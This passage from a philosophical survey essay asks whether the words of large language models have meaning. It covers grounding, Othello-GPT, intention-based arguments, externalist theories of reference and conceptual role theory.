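How much could an ideal learner get from such examples? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied this mathematically. They start from assertions, statements in a text that two expressions have the same value, like those in unit tests. Merrill and colleagues then give the learner something much better than a pile of text. It can ask, about any two expressions $e$ and $e'$ and any surrounding text $\kappa$, whether they have the same value there:

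$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner succeeds if it can give every expression an internal label, and those labels are enough to work out which expressions have the same value in any given context.

In some languages this is always possible. One example is a language of simple sums, where an expression such as "2+2" has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals "2+2". The first match is "4", so the learner labels "2+2" with the position of "4" in the list. The same procedure gives "1+3" the same label. The learner can now tell whether any two sums are equal, although it was never given the meaning of any numeral. Merrill and colleagues show that the result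 extends to other relations, such as entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another.

A learner may be unable to work out meaning from text when the value of an expression depends on its context, as it does with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages with a hidden number M. Each program checks whether some stated number n is less than M, but M's value is never given. The learner has to find out when the check has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1000 and gets a yes each time. M could be 1001, in which case the check fails for n = 5000, or infinite, in which case it never fails. However many yes answers the learner gets before it stops, M could still be either finite or infinite, so no procedure is guaranteed to succeed.

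This result is weaker evidence against text-only learning than it sounds. The theorem's standard is a learner that never makes a mistake in any context, which human speakers don't meet either. Someone who could run the programs but did not know M would have the same problem, since each run gives one answer for one value of n. The problem comes from having finitely many observations, and access to the world would not solve it unless that access included M. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code.

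Context-dependence is not always such an obstacle in practice. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) that Wu and colleagues trained to work out the values of variables in simple programs. If a program sets a to 3, then b to a, then c to b, the model has to follow the chain to find that c is 3. Interventions showed that it had developed a general method that did not depend on the particular variables or values.

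The possibility result is limited because the learner's labels record which expressions share a value, but not what that value is.

### Pictures and translations

Models can also learn from text how similar things are to one another. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models of text and models of images develop increasingly similar embeddings as the models and their training sets grow. If that is right, it might be possible to match words with the unpaired photographs without any captioned examples.

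Here is how that could work. In a text model, let "dog" and "cat" be 2 units apart, "dog" and "car" 7, and "cat" and "car" 8. An image model has sorted photographs into three unlabelled groups. Groups A and C are 2 apart, A and B are 7 apart, and B and C are 8 apart. Only one pairing fits all three distances: A is dog, B is car and C is cat. Real distances agree only roughly, so a program has to search for the pairing $\pi$ with the least total mismatch between the distances $D$ in one space and $D'$ in the other:

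$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \left( D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} \right)^2$$

With ten items there are already 3,628,800 pairings to choose from.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, were the first to study whether this is feasible. They devised a better search method and tested it on four datasets with a range of vision and language models. In many cases it found the right matches without any paired examples. They also built an image classifier that achieved non-trivial accuracy without captions or labels. The matching did not work for every set of items, so they developed a way to find sets for which a good match was likely. The toy example suggests why this is necessary. If dogs and cats were equally far from cars, there would be no way to tell from the distances which was which. In November 2026, researchers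 were still working to make the matching reliable, for instance by combining several models, as in *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026).

Bender and Koller held that text, even with photographs not paired with it, leaves out what English words refer to. For some categories, it seems that the link between words and what they refer to can be recovered from the two collections together. This falls well short of answering questions about a particular photograph, as their test required. Recovering the link also requires a second model, trained on pictures, and a procedure that compares it with the language model.

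Programs can use the same kind of similarity to learn to translate without parallel texts, the case that Bender and Koller thought most awkward for their view. If "dog" has roughly the same neighbours in English as "chien" has in French, a program can line up the two vocabularies without a dictionary. It can then translate sentences into the other language and back, and train on the differences between the result and the original. Such systems do best with related languages and large amounts of similar text. They do much worse with distant languages, so they haven't clearly matched ordinary translation systems overall. Today's chatbots translate very well, but this doesn't show that translation can be learned without parallel texts, because their training text contains many books and websites in more than one language.

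Even if a model translated perfectly, Bender and Koller could still reply that translation may not require understanding. A translator has to match an English expression with a French one that has the same meaning. Like the labels that Merrill and colleagues describe, this knowledge covers which expressions match but not what they are about.

### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that a model can represent something beyond its text comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. A transcript of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, not which discs were turned over, so a reader has to use the rules to work out the position.

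In work that Millière and Buckner survey, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of Othello games, with no board or rules provided. Probes could still decode the state of the board from the model's activations, and Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes were enough. Researchers also changed the activations so that a probe would decode a particular disc as the opposite colour. The model then produced moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the transcript it was given described a different one.

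So the model meets both conditions. Its activations carry information about the board, and its choice of moves depends on that information. Millière and Buckner think it has a world model in a minimal sense, which is an internal structure that mirrors the entities and relations in its surroundings and that it relies on to succeed. They add two reservations.

The first concerns how the model arrives at the position. Later studies found that it uses what one group called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate local rules, rather than the single procedure a programmer would write to update the board after every move. Some of the rules conflict, but the model adds them up to reach an answer that is usually right. Under one such rule, for example, a certain square might be treated as having probably changed hands if someone has just played two squares away from it. The model can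 go wrong in an unusual position where several rules give wrong results together. This affects how good its picture of the board is more than whether it has one. Plenty of people find their way around a city by remembered routes that don't quite form a consistent map.

The second reservation is that nobody has found Othello-GPT using its representation of the board to plan, by trying out sequences of moves to find a winning one. If a world model has to support planning, this representation may not be one. But Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, not to win, so its training did little to encourage planning. Its apparent failure to plan is therefore not good evidence about models whose training does reward planning.

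### From structure to the world

There is some evidence that models also pick up parts of the structure of the things people write about, which, unlike Othello, do not form a small closed world with exact rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, cites several studies. One probed a range of language models for the coordinates of cities and for which countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. In another, researchers drew grids out of text characters and showed GPT-3 how a few direction words applied to them. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the grids, which smaller models could not do.

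Capturing the structure of the world in this way can't be enough, on its own, for a model to represent the world. If someone turns an Othello board through 180 degrees, the starting position and the rules stay the same, so an internal map of the board fits the turned board just as well. The token "D3" stands for one square rather than the one opposite because of how people who write transcripts use it. More generally, as Mollo and Millière point out, there are indefinitely many coherent networks of relations, and something has to determine which of them belongs to our world.

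They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, solves this problem. Linking words to images doesn't supply that connection, because inside a model an image is another list of numbers, and how those numbers come to be about anything still needs explaining. This also limits what blind matching can show.

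Mollo and Millière argue this point with a thought experiment. Implants called sensorigraphs record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would link the word "coconut" to the look, taste and weight of coconuts. Yet it would have no more direct contact with coconuts than a language model has, since both learn to continue records that people left behind. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

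Their own account sets two conditions for a representation. The state must carry information about its object through some causal connection, and a process must have shaped the state by selecting it for carrying that information, which gives it that function. Text provides an indirect causal connection, because what people write about Canberra depends in part on Canberra. The second condition is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin had argued in 2021 that pretraining is the wrong kind of selection, since it rewards a model for predicting words, regardless of the facts.

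Suppose a web page wrongly says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. During pretraining on that page, a model is penalised more for giving a high probability to "Canberra" than for predicting "Sydney". In post-training, a person who checks the answers will prefer "Canberra". Mollo and Millière argue that post-training changes the function of the model's states. Training now favours states because they help to produce true answers, so a state selected this way can misrepresent Australia, whereas before it could only mispredict text. They argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that such a model understands anything or knows what truth is. Looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which circulated for years before a journal published it in 2026, they observe that post-training of this kind has become increasingly central to what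 models can do.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe to be true, so a model does better by repeating a misconception that its raters share. Perhaps, then, the function of its states is to track what raters will approve of. Mollo and Millière could answer that frogs also sometimes profit from snapping at the wrong thing, and that function depends on what explains success overall. Where raters mostly check the facts, the facts explain the model's success. This reply is reasonable for questions about capital cities but not for questions that raters can't check, which suggests that a model might represent some parts of the world and not others. Programs that mark answers automatically avoid the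 problem of mistaken raters, but they work mainly for mathematics and code.

It is also doubtful how much post-training selects. Most of a model's internal states form during pretraining, and later training may do little more than make some of them more prominent. This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because existing traits can acquire new functions. Feathers probably evolved for warmth and acquired a second function because flight later became part of the reason birds kept them. But the argument then requires evidence that particular states survived post-training because they contributed to true answers, and the fact that developers rewarded accuracy isn't enough to show this. Interventions could provide some of that evidence by showing that a model's accuracy depends on a given state both before and after post-training.

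A more basic objection is that no amount of marking connects a model to Canberra. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia learned it from others and have never been there, but they have lived in some town and can understand a description of the city in terms of streets and buildings they have seen. A text-only model has no such experience to draw on. This matters only if some words must get their meaning from direct experience before others can get theirs from description. Mollo and Millière deny that any words must, since on their account experience grounds a word only by providing the right causes and history of selection, which can also come from elsewhere.

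## Whether words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything

Experience is not the only thing that a model might lack. People who write "Canberra" normally intend to write about Canberra, and some philosophers think that without such an intention the word on the screen means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

- (a) An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, together with beliefs about what expressions mean.
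- (b) Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
- (c) Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Bender and Koller argued that a model cannot learn what words mean, but this leaves open the possibility that its words mean something anyway. The present argument excludes that possibility. Premise (a) alone rules out the intermediate positions, because they hold that a model's words can have meaning with no intentions behind them. If (a) is true, anyone who thinks that a chatbot's "Madrid" names Madrid must also think that the chatbot has some intentions.

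### Bats, glasses and boots

Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but it is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. Her listeners have every reason to adopt an interpretation that would make it true, but that interpretation doesn't determine what she said, because she meant the animal. The one exception is when Sita only reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, without knowing which kind they had in mind. The earlier speaker's intention then determines what "bat" means in her report.

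Pronouns raise the same problem. On reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most people will suppose that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, they will suppose that Sita was wearing them. Maya could also have been wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita Maya's. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, so if a model with no intentions produced the sentences, there would be no fact about which reading was correct. They extend the point to words such as "tall". "Malik is quite tall", said of a 130-centimetre five-year-old, is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

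These cases show that a speaker's intention determines which meaning applies when there is one, but they leave open whether something else could do so when there isn't. If a chatbot has been answering questions about caves and then writes "bat", the conversation might determine that the word means the animal. Even if nothing determines a single meaning, the sentence has several possible meanings rather than none, and all four readings of the example still say that one of the women was wearing red glasses.

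Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that would answer this. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions attach meanings to them, but conventions vary from place to place. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car. So the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which English Sita is speaking, and that depends on her intention. If intentions are needed to select a language, a text with no intention behind it isn't in English at all, so it can't be ambiguous between English meanings.

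Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that intention has limits. Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. So a community's conventions help determine what words mean, and the dispute is over whether they could do so alone. Suppose a British driver asks a chatbot where the spare tyre is, and it replies "in the boot". It would be odd to deny that the reply is in British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it only seems to be, because the driver reads it that way. Intuitions about the example can't decide between these answers. That takes a theory of what makes a word belong to one language rather than another, which externalists offer.

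### A weaker notion of intention

Premise (a) seems to demand too much of ordinary speakers. Few people think about conventions when they talk, and a small child can use "bat" correctly without the concept of a convention or of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes they require of speakers are implicit. An implicit attitude carries information without putting it into concepts. The person who has it may be unable to express it, but it shows in their behaviour.

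On their account, Sita has two concepts that correspond to the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. Suppose a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window". Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that this belief explains her words. She doesn't need a further thought about communicating.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of over-intellectualising, but it makes premise (b) harder to defend. If an intention were a conscious plan to communicate something, many people would agree that models have none. Now the requirement is roughly that an internal state with the right content should lead to the words. Researchers can look for such states with probes and interventions, so whether (b) is true depends on what they find.

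### Do models lack implicit intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking so, starting with tokenisation. A common method builds a model's vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. The vocabulary may therefore include "ea", which means nothing, and many tokens will not match words or meaningful parts of words. They conclude that the model loses even the information about which units have meanings. But no information is lost, since joining the tokens restores the text. The model isn't given labels for the meaningful units, but neither are infants, who have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. Models evidently find them too, or they could not keep track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular.

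They add that engineers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors (the lists of numbers it works with) shows that they stand for language. That is true of an untrained network. But nerve cells also use much the same kind of signal for sights and sounds, and what information a signal carries depends on how the brain has developed.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes the letters "bat" in the same vector whether they refer to the animal or to the equipment, so no internal state could settle which one its output means. But the vector is the same only at the first step of processing. As with "bank" after "river" or "money", later layers give "bat" one vector after a paragraph about caves and another after a paragraph about cricket. Strictly, the state that produces the word is the one just before it appears. That state also draws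 on everything earlier in the conversation, so a discussion of caves can make the model more likely to produce "bat". If someone asks for a random sentence and the model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be nothing in the context or the model to favour either meaning. They may be right that "bat" has no definite reference in such cases, but these cases are unusual.

According to the argument from training, developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models have are about which tokens go together, and any intentions they have are to predict the next one. This is the redescription fallacy again, since Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet it relies on information about the board. The description also fits post-training poorly, because developers then reward correct answers.

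Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting reason comes from comparing a language model with a person answering a question. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands which places the names refer to and remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, near the university. These beliefs and her wish to answer honestly lead her to say so. They say a model instead computes which tokens are likely to follow others, and has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only stored information about sequences of tokens.

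Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simpler case of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns of activation they could label by the texts that trigger them, and traced which features influenced which others. "Dallas" activated features related to Texas, "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital, and together these raised the probability of "Austin". There was also a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both methods at once.

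The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model relies on an intermediate step about the state, because changing only that step changed the answer to match. It also counts against the claim that models retrieve nothing but sequences of tokens, because "Texas" was not in the sequence and the same stored information about capitals worked when the researchers supplied a different state.

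The experiment is weaker evidence about intention. The intervention would work equally well whether the features stand for Texas or only for words and facts that go with "Texas". Deciding between these takes a theory of what gives an internal state its content, such as Mollo and Millière's. The tracing method also uses a simplified substitute for the model, which captures only part of the model's computation. And the result doesn't suggest that the model wanted to inform anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of implicit intention doesn't clearly require this, though elsewhere they say that a speaker needs some belief about how others will take her words. If the Texas features do have content, the model comes close to meeting the definition. If the definition also requires an audience in mind, the experiment doesn't show whether the model meets it, but the definition also becomes harder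 for young children to meet.

Their last reason is that a model picks its tokens partly at random. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes the model's probabilities before the draw:

$$P_T(t) = \frac{P(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's original probability for token $t$, and the sum runs over all tokens $u$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 0.94, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.67. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1.

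People vary their wording too, but according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the alternatives Sita chooses among all express the same belief. A model may draw from tokens that lead to incompatible answers, and since each token affects the next, one draw can change the whole reply. This objection is good in some cases. If a model names one train line on half of its attempts and another on the rest, no single thought explains what it wrote. But often nearly all the probability falls on one answer, or on different ways of putting it, and then the draw makes little difference to the reply's meaning. The objection supports denying an intention behind some outputs, such as invented facts that change from one attempt to the next, but not behind all of them.

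### Chains of use

Premise (a) could be false even if models had no intentions. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. In the best-known account, the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, who pass the name on. A person far along this chain may know only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. When they say "Feynman", they still refer to Feynman, because the chain began with him.

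In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to models. In their example, a logic student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which said that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Apart from trivialities, such as that people call him "Peano", the only thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If beliefs determined reference, Luke's text would be a true statement about Gödel, but it is a false statement about Peano. If ants crawling in the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like the same sentence, the trail would not be about anybody. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

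A model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name from the same community. The words in its training data have a history, which can determine what they refer to even if their user knows nothing about it. So it is misleading to say that a model has only form to work with. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine someone called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write normal messages, most people would say that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

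Izzy presumably has intentions, though, and Kripke thought that people inherit a name's reference only if they intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from the chain but isn't using it for the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that, if an intention is necessary, it can only be an implicit one to follow the community's use, since many children who use names correctly could not describe such an intention. They leave open whether models have it, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

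Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that history matters but think that models cannot defer even implicitly. They also argue that a general intention to follow the community doesn't settle what "bat" means, because the community uses the word for both things. They raise a related problem for an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever, which proposes that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information about it in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text that uses the name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training, but the chatbot gets the credit score from the customer's record, which is in its context. If reference depends on the source of the information the system is using at the time,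 "Muhammad" refers to the customer.

### Borrowing a name without intending to

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, is one of two philosophers who have tried to explain how a model could inherit reference without any intention to defer. Koch argues that the intention matters in people because they are free to take up a name and use it for something else, as the aardvark's owner does. When they first learn a name, they need to intend to use it as others do. Later they use it without thinking, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to change it. A model cannot decide to change a name's reference, because its developers built it to use words as its training texts use them. Its design therefore keeps reference constant, as intentions do in people.

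The philosopher Mitchell Green objects that models do not use words as people do, since they process vectors and cannot see a red ball they describe. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim is about which practice the model continues, not how it does so. People can refer to things they couldn't recognise, and someone unable to apologise could still use names.

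The appeal to design needs some adjustment. Koch thinks that the way developers build models prevents cases like the aardvark's, but a user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is an aardvark and ask what to feed him. The chatbot's "Napoleon" then refers to the aardvark, if it refers to anything. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user for the length of a conversation, which suggests that the design has to keep the model on whichever chain the context calls for, even if another is more common in the training data. Current chatbots generally do this well, because of the same sensitivity to context that lets them tell the two senses of "bat" apart. This doesn't settle the case of names that a model coins itself, which have no earlier use to continue.

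*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's view that models join human chains of naming, but argues that their outputs can still have meaning because of what their designers intended. Designers certainly intend a chatbot to produce English, which would help answer the argument that intentions are needed to determine which language is being used. But they have no intention about a particular "bat" in a reply they will never see, so their intentions don't explain what an ambiguous word means on a given occasion.

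Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, argues that words can refer without a speaker's intentions. On her "austere" account, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. She appeals to the competence of children and to cases of involuntary reference. For example, someone who blurts out a former partner's name against their will has still named that person. In the abstract of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from their users' beliefs and intentions and the meaning they get from the language itself. On her view, human speech has both kinds and a model's words have only the second, which is enough for their meaning not to be an illusion.

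One worry about the austere account is that it makes reference too easy, since a parrot that repeats "Napoleon" would produce a word that refers to the emperor. Defenders can accept this by separating what a word refers to from what its user refers to. Koch makes this separation, as do Mandelkern and Linzen, and they defend only the claim about words. The parrot's word then refers to Napoleon, as it would on a tape recording, even though the parrot has nobody in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to this view when they allow that Sita can report that someone mentioned a bat even if she doesn't know which kind was meant. But they would insist that she at least intends to pass on what the other speaker said.

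In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) doubts that a word's history can explain what it refers to, as externalists want it to. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O, but it involves oxygen just as much, since every sample of H₂O contains oxygen. Yet "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. An explanation of why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen has to cite something that is true of only one of them. The word's first use doesn't help, since oxygen was present then too. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure H₂O and not for pure oxygen. But chemists apply the word differently in different experiments, and in the laboratory kitchen they use it as loosely as anyone else. Speakers would seem to need beliefs or intentions to defer to only the right uses.

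This shows that a causal history alone is not specific enough to give a word its reference in the first place. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model can borrow a reference. People had already established whatever makes "water" refer to water and not to oxygen before they wrote the texts on which developers train models. They may have needed many beliefs and intentions to do so, but a borrower like Luke doesn't have to repeat that work. Ostertag agrees that if borrowing requires no deference, or if models have the relevant intentions, then nothing in principle stops their words from referring. He doubts both. As Ostertag reads Kripke, speakers' intentions are themselves the links of the chain, and an account without them is a different theory of reference. Koch and Pepp therefore cannot cite Kripke in support, but the cases of automatic and involuntary speech do give independent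 support to a theory that requires less of speakers.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Another reply to the sceptics puts much less weight on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. "Postage stamp" does apply to things, but nobody has considered every possible stamp, including ones made of glass, too small to see or existing only online. People know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. On this view, the term's meaning lies in its links with payment, letters and delivery.

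If that is right, a model that has learned these links has learned much of what "postage stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of the links because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movement because gravity produced it. They don't think models have all of human meaning, since reference and physical appearance are part of the role of some words, and a model trained on text lacks those parts. But people used "water" meaningfully before they knew about H₂O, and learning the formula enriched the concept. Similarly, an octopus that doesn't know what coconuts look like could still have part of the concept of a coconut.

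They also reject premise (b). A model's main function is to turn internal states into language and back again. If those states have conceptual roles, then what the model writes expresses them, and in one sense the model intends what it writes. In another sense, intending what one writes involves planning what a sentence should achieve, and they think large models probably do this in some implicit way. In 2022 there was little direct evidence of such planning. The first sense is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of implicit intention, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether a model's states have content.

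The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss, shows that two words can have the same conceptual role but refer to different things. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same conclusions, yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. What a word refers to matters little for "perpetual motion machine" but a great deal for "Madrid", because whether a sentence about Madrid is true depends on what happens in that particular city. A defender of models could combine the two theories, using conceptual roles to explain what a model grasps and chains of use to explain what its words refer to.

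Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word's role in inference is not enough to give it meaning, even for logical words, which seem to suit the theory best. Suppose "and" gets its meaning from two rules that people follow. From two statements, one may infer the statement that joins them with "and", and from the joined statement, one may infer either part. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on. But "on" could stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp, and a gate in an electrical panel doesn't express the concept of conjunction. The structure gives "and" its meaning only if "and" joins statements that can be true or false. They conclude that, since a model's sentences express no statements, its "and" means nothing.

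The comparison is fair to a theory that considers "and" by itself, but using it against models assumes that the sentences joined by "and" are meaningless, which is the point in dispute. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that "and" gets its meaning together with thousands of other words, in a network far more constrained than a single gate. But Mollo and Millière's point still applies, since many coherent networks of relations don't belong to our world.

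Millière and Buckner list further difficulties. If the meaning of a word depends on its links with all others, then any change anywhere alters every meaning, and no two people ever mean quite the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill treat this interdependence as a strength of their view, and say that the invention of the credit card slightly changed the concept of a postage stamp. They would have to say that communication needs only similar meanings. It is also unclear whether learned associations amount to inferences. A model can learn that "delivered" often follows "stamp" and "letter", but that is a fact about frequency, whereas a rule of inference determines what somebody ought to conclude. The Dallas experiment weakens this objection somewhat, because a step from a city to its state and then to the state's capital looks more like an inference than an association. Finally, Ned Block's influential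 version of the theory requires roles that connect perception with action. A text-only model has nothing that clearly counts as either, though systems that process images and operate tools have a better claim.

### Why meaningless text would still be useful

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which would be surprising if what chatbots write meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. If Sita sees an ant trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", she will automatically read it as a sentence and may think of the animal or the sports equipment. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. If asked, she will agree that the trail itself means nothing.

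Readers treat a chatbot's output in the same way, but gain more from it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant, and because it is more likely to teach them something. A user who took it to mean a cricket bat would be choosing a useless interpretation, but would not be misunderstanding the chatbot, since there is nothing to understand. The answer is also not testimony, because nobody has asserted anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people gain knowledge from it.

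This explains why the output seems meaningful, but not why reading it as English works so well. Reading a good chatbot's replies as English yields truths on thousands of subjects, while reading ant trails that way would yield very few. The obvious explanation is that developers trained the model on what English speakers wrote and rewarded it for answers that were correct in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still call the meaning ersatz, because no intention lies behind the words. But the ant trail is a poor comparison, since it has no such history.

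Their view also changes what counts as a mistake. If a chatbot writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", most people would say it has written something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that the sentence is false on its most natural interpretation, and that a reader who reads it that way and trusts it will form a false belief.

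## Using language without beliefs or intentions

If a chatbot writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", most people would say that the sentence is false. On the intermediate positions, they are right, even if no belief or intention lies behind the sentence. Its meaning must then come from somewhere else, such as the practices of a community or the texts that the model learned from. A name that the model has made up is hard for any such account to explain, because nobody has used the name before. Whether a chatbot's sentences have meaning is also a separate question from whether the chatbot uses them to do things such as assert or promise.

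### Grindrod on minds and words

A metasemantics is a theory of what makes something mean what it does. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) distinguishes metasemantic theories about minds, which explain how a memory or a perception comes to be about something, from those about language, which explain how words and people's uses of them get their meaning. Philosophers who ask whether a model's words mean anything have mostly applied theories about minds. Mollo and Millière, for example, ask whether training gives a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. Grindrod thinks that models fail this test, and that it is the wrong way to decide whether their words mean anything.

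Grindrod argues that models' internal states lack a function that involves the world. To show this, Grindrod imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model would probably learn to continue texts in that language very well, so skill at prediction doesn't give internal states such a function. Mollo and Millière agree, but think post-training supplies one. Grindrod finds it odd that such a "relatively marginal" procedure could make the difference, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it.

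That was a fair description of GPT-3, but post-training now accounts for much more of what models can do. Millière and Buckner also point out that post-training optimises models for functions beyond predicting the next token. Even a small step can be essential, just as marking the scale is a small part of making a thermometer but is needed to read the temperature in degrees.

Grindrod's case for meaningful words does not depend on this criticism. It runs as follows:

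1. Whether a system uses words meaningfully depends on the conditions that a good theory of linguistic meaning sets for using a language.
2. On at least two such theories, a user can meet these conditions by drawing on a language that already has meaning, without any intention to communicate.
3. Language models draw on existing languages in the way that these theories require.
4. Therefore language models use words meaningfully.

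The philosopher Paul Grice's view that linguistic meaning comes from speakers' intentions poses a challenge to Premise 2. Grindrod borrows a reply from Emma Borg's *Intention-Based Semantics* (2008). Grice may be right that conventions begin when somebody intends a sound to stand for something and others take it up, but it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses the sound needs the same intention. Similarly, a path that people made to get to church still leads there for someone who walks along it with no destination in mind.

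### Consumers of names

The first of Grindrod's theories comes from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Some members of the community are producers, who deal with the bearer directly. They can recognise and point to the bearer, and they add what they learn to the shared information. Consumers have only the information passed on to them. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but they still use it to refer to Aristotle. Even if some of the information is wrong, the name still refers to whoever the producers were dealing with.

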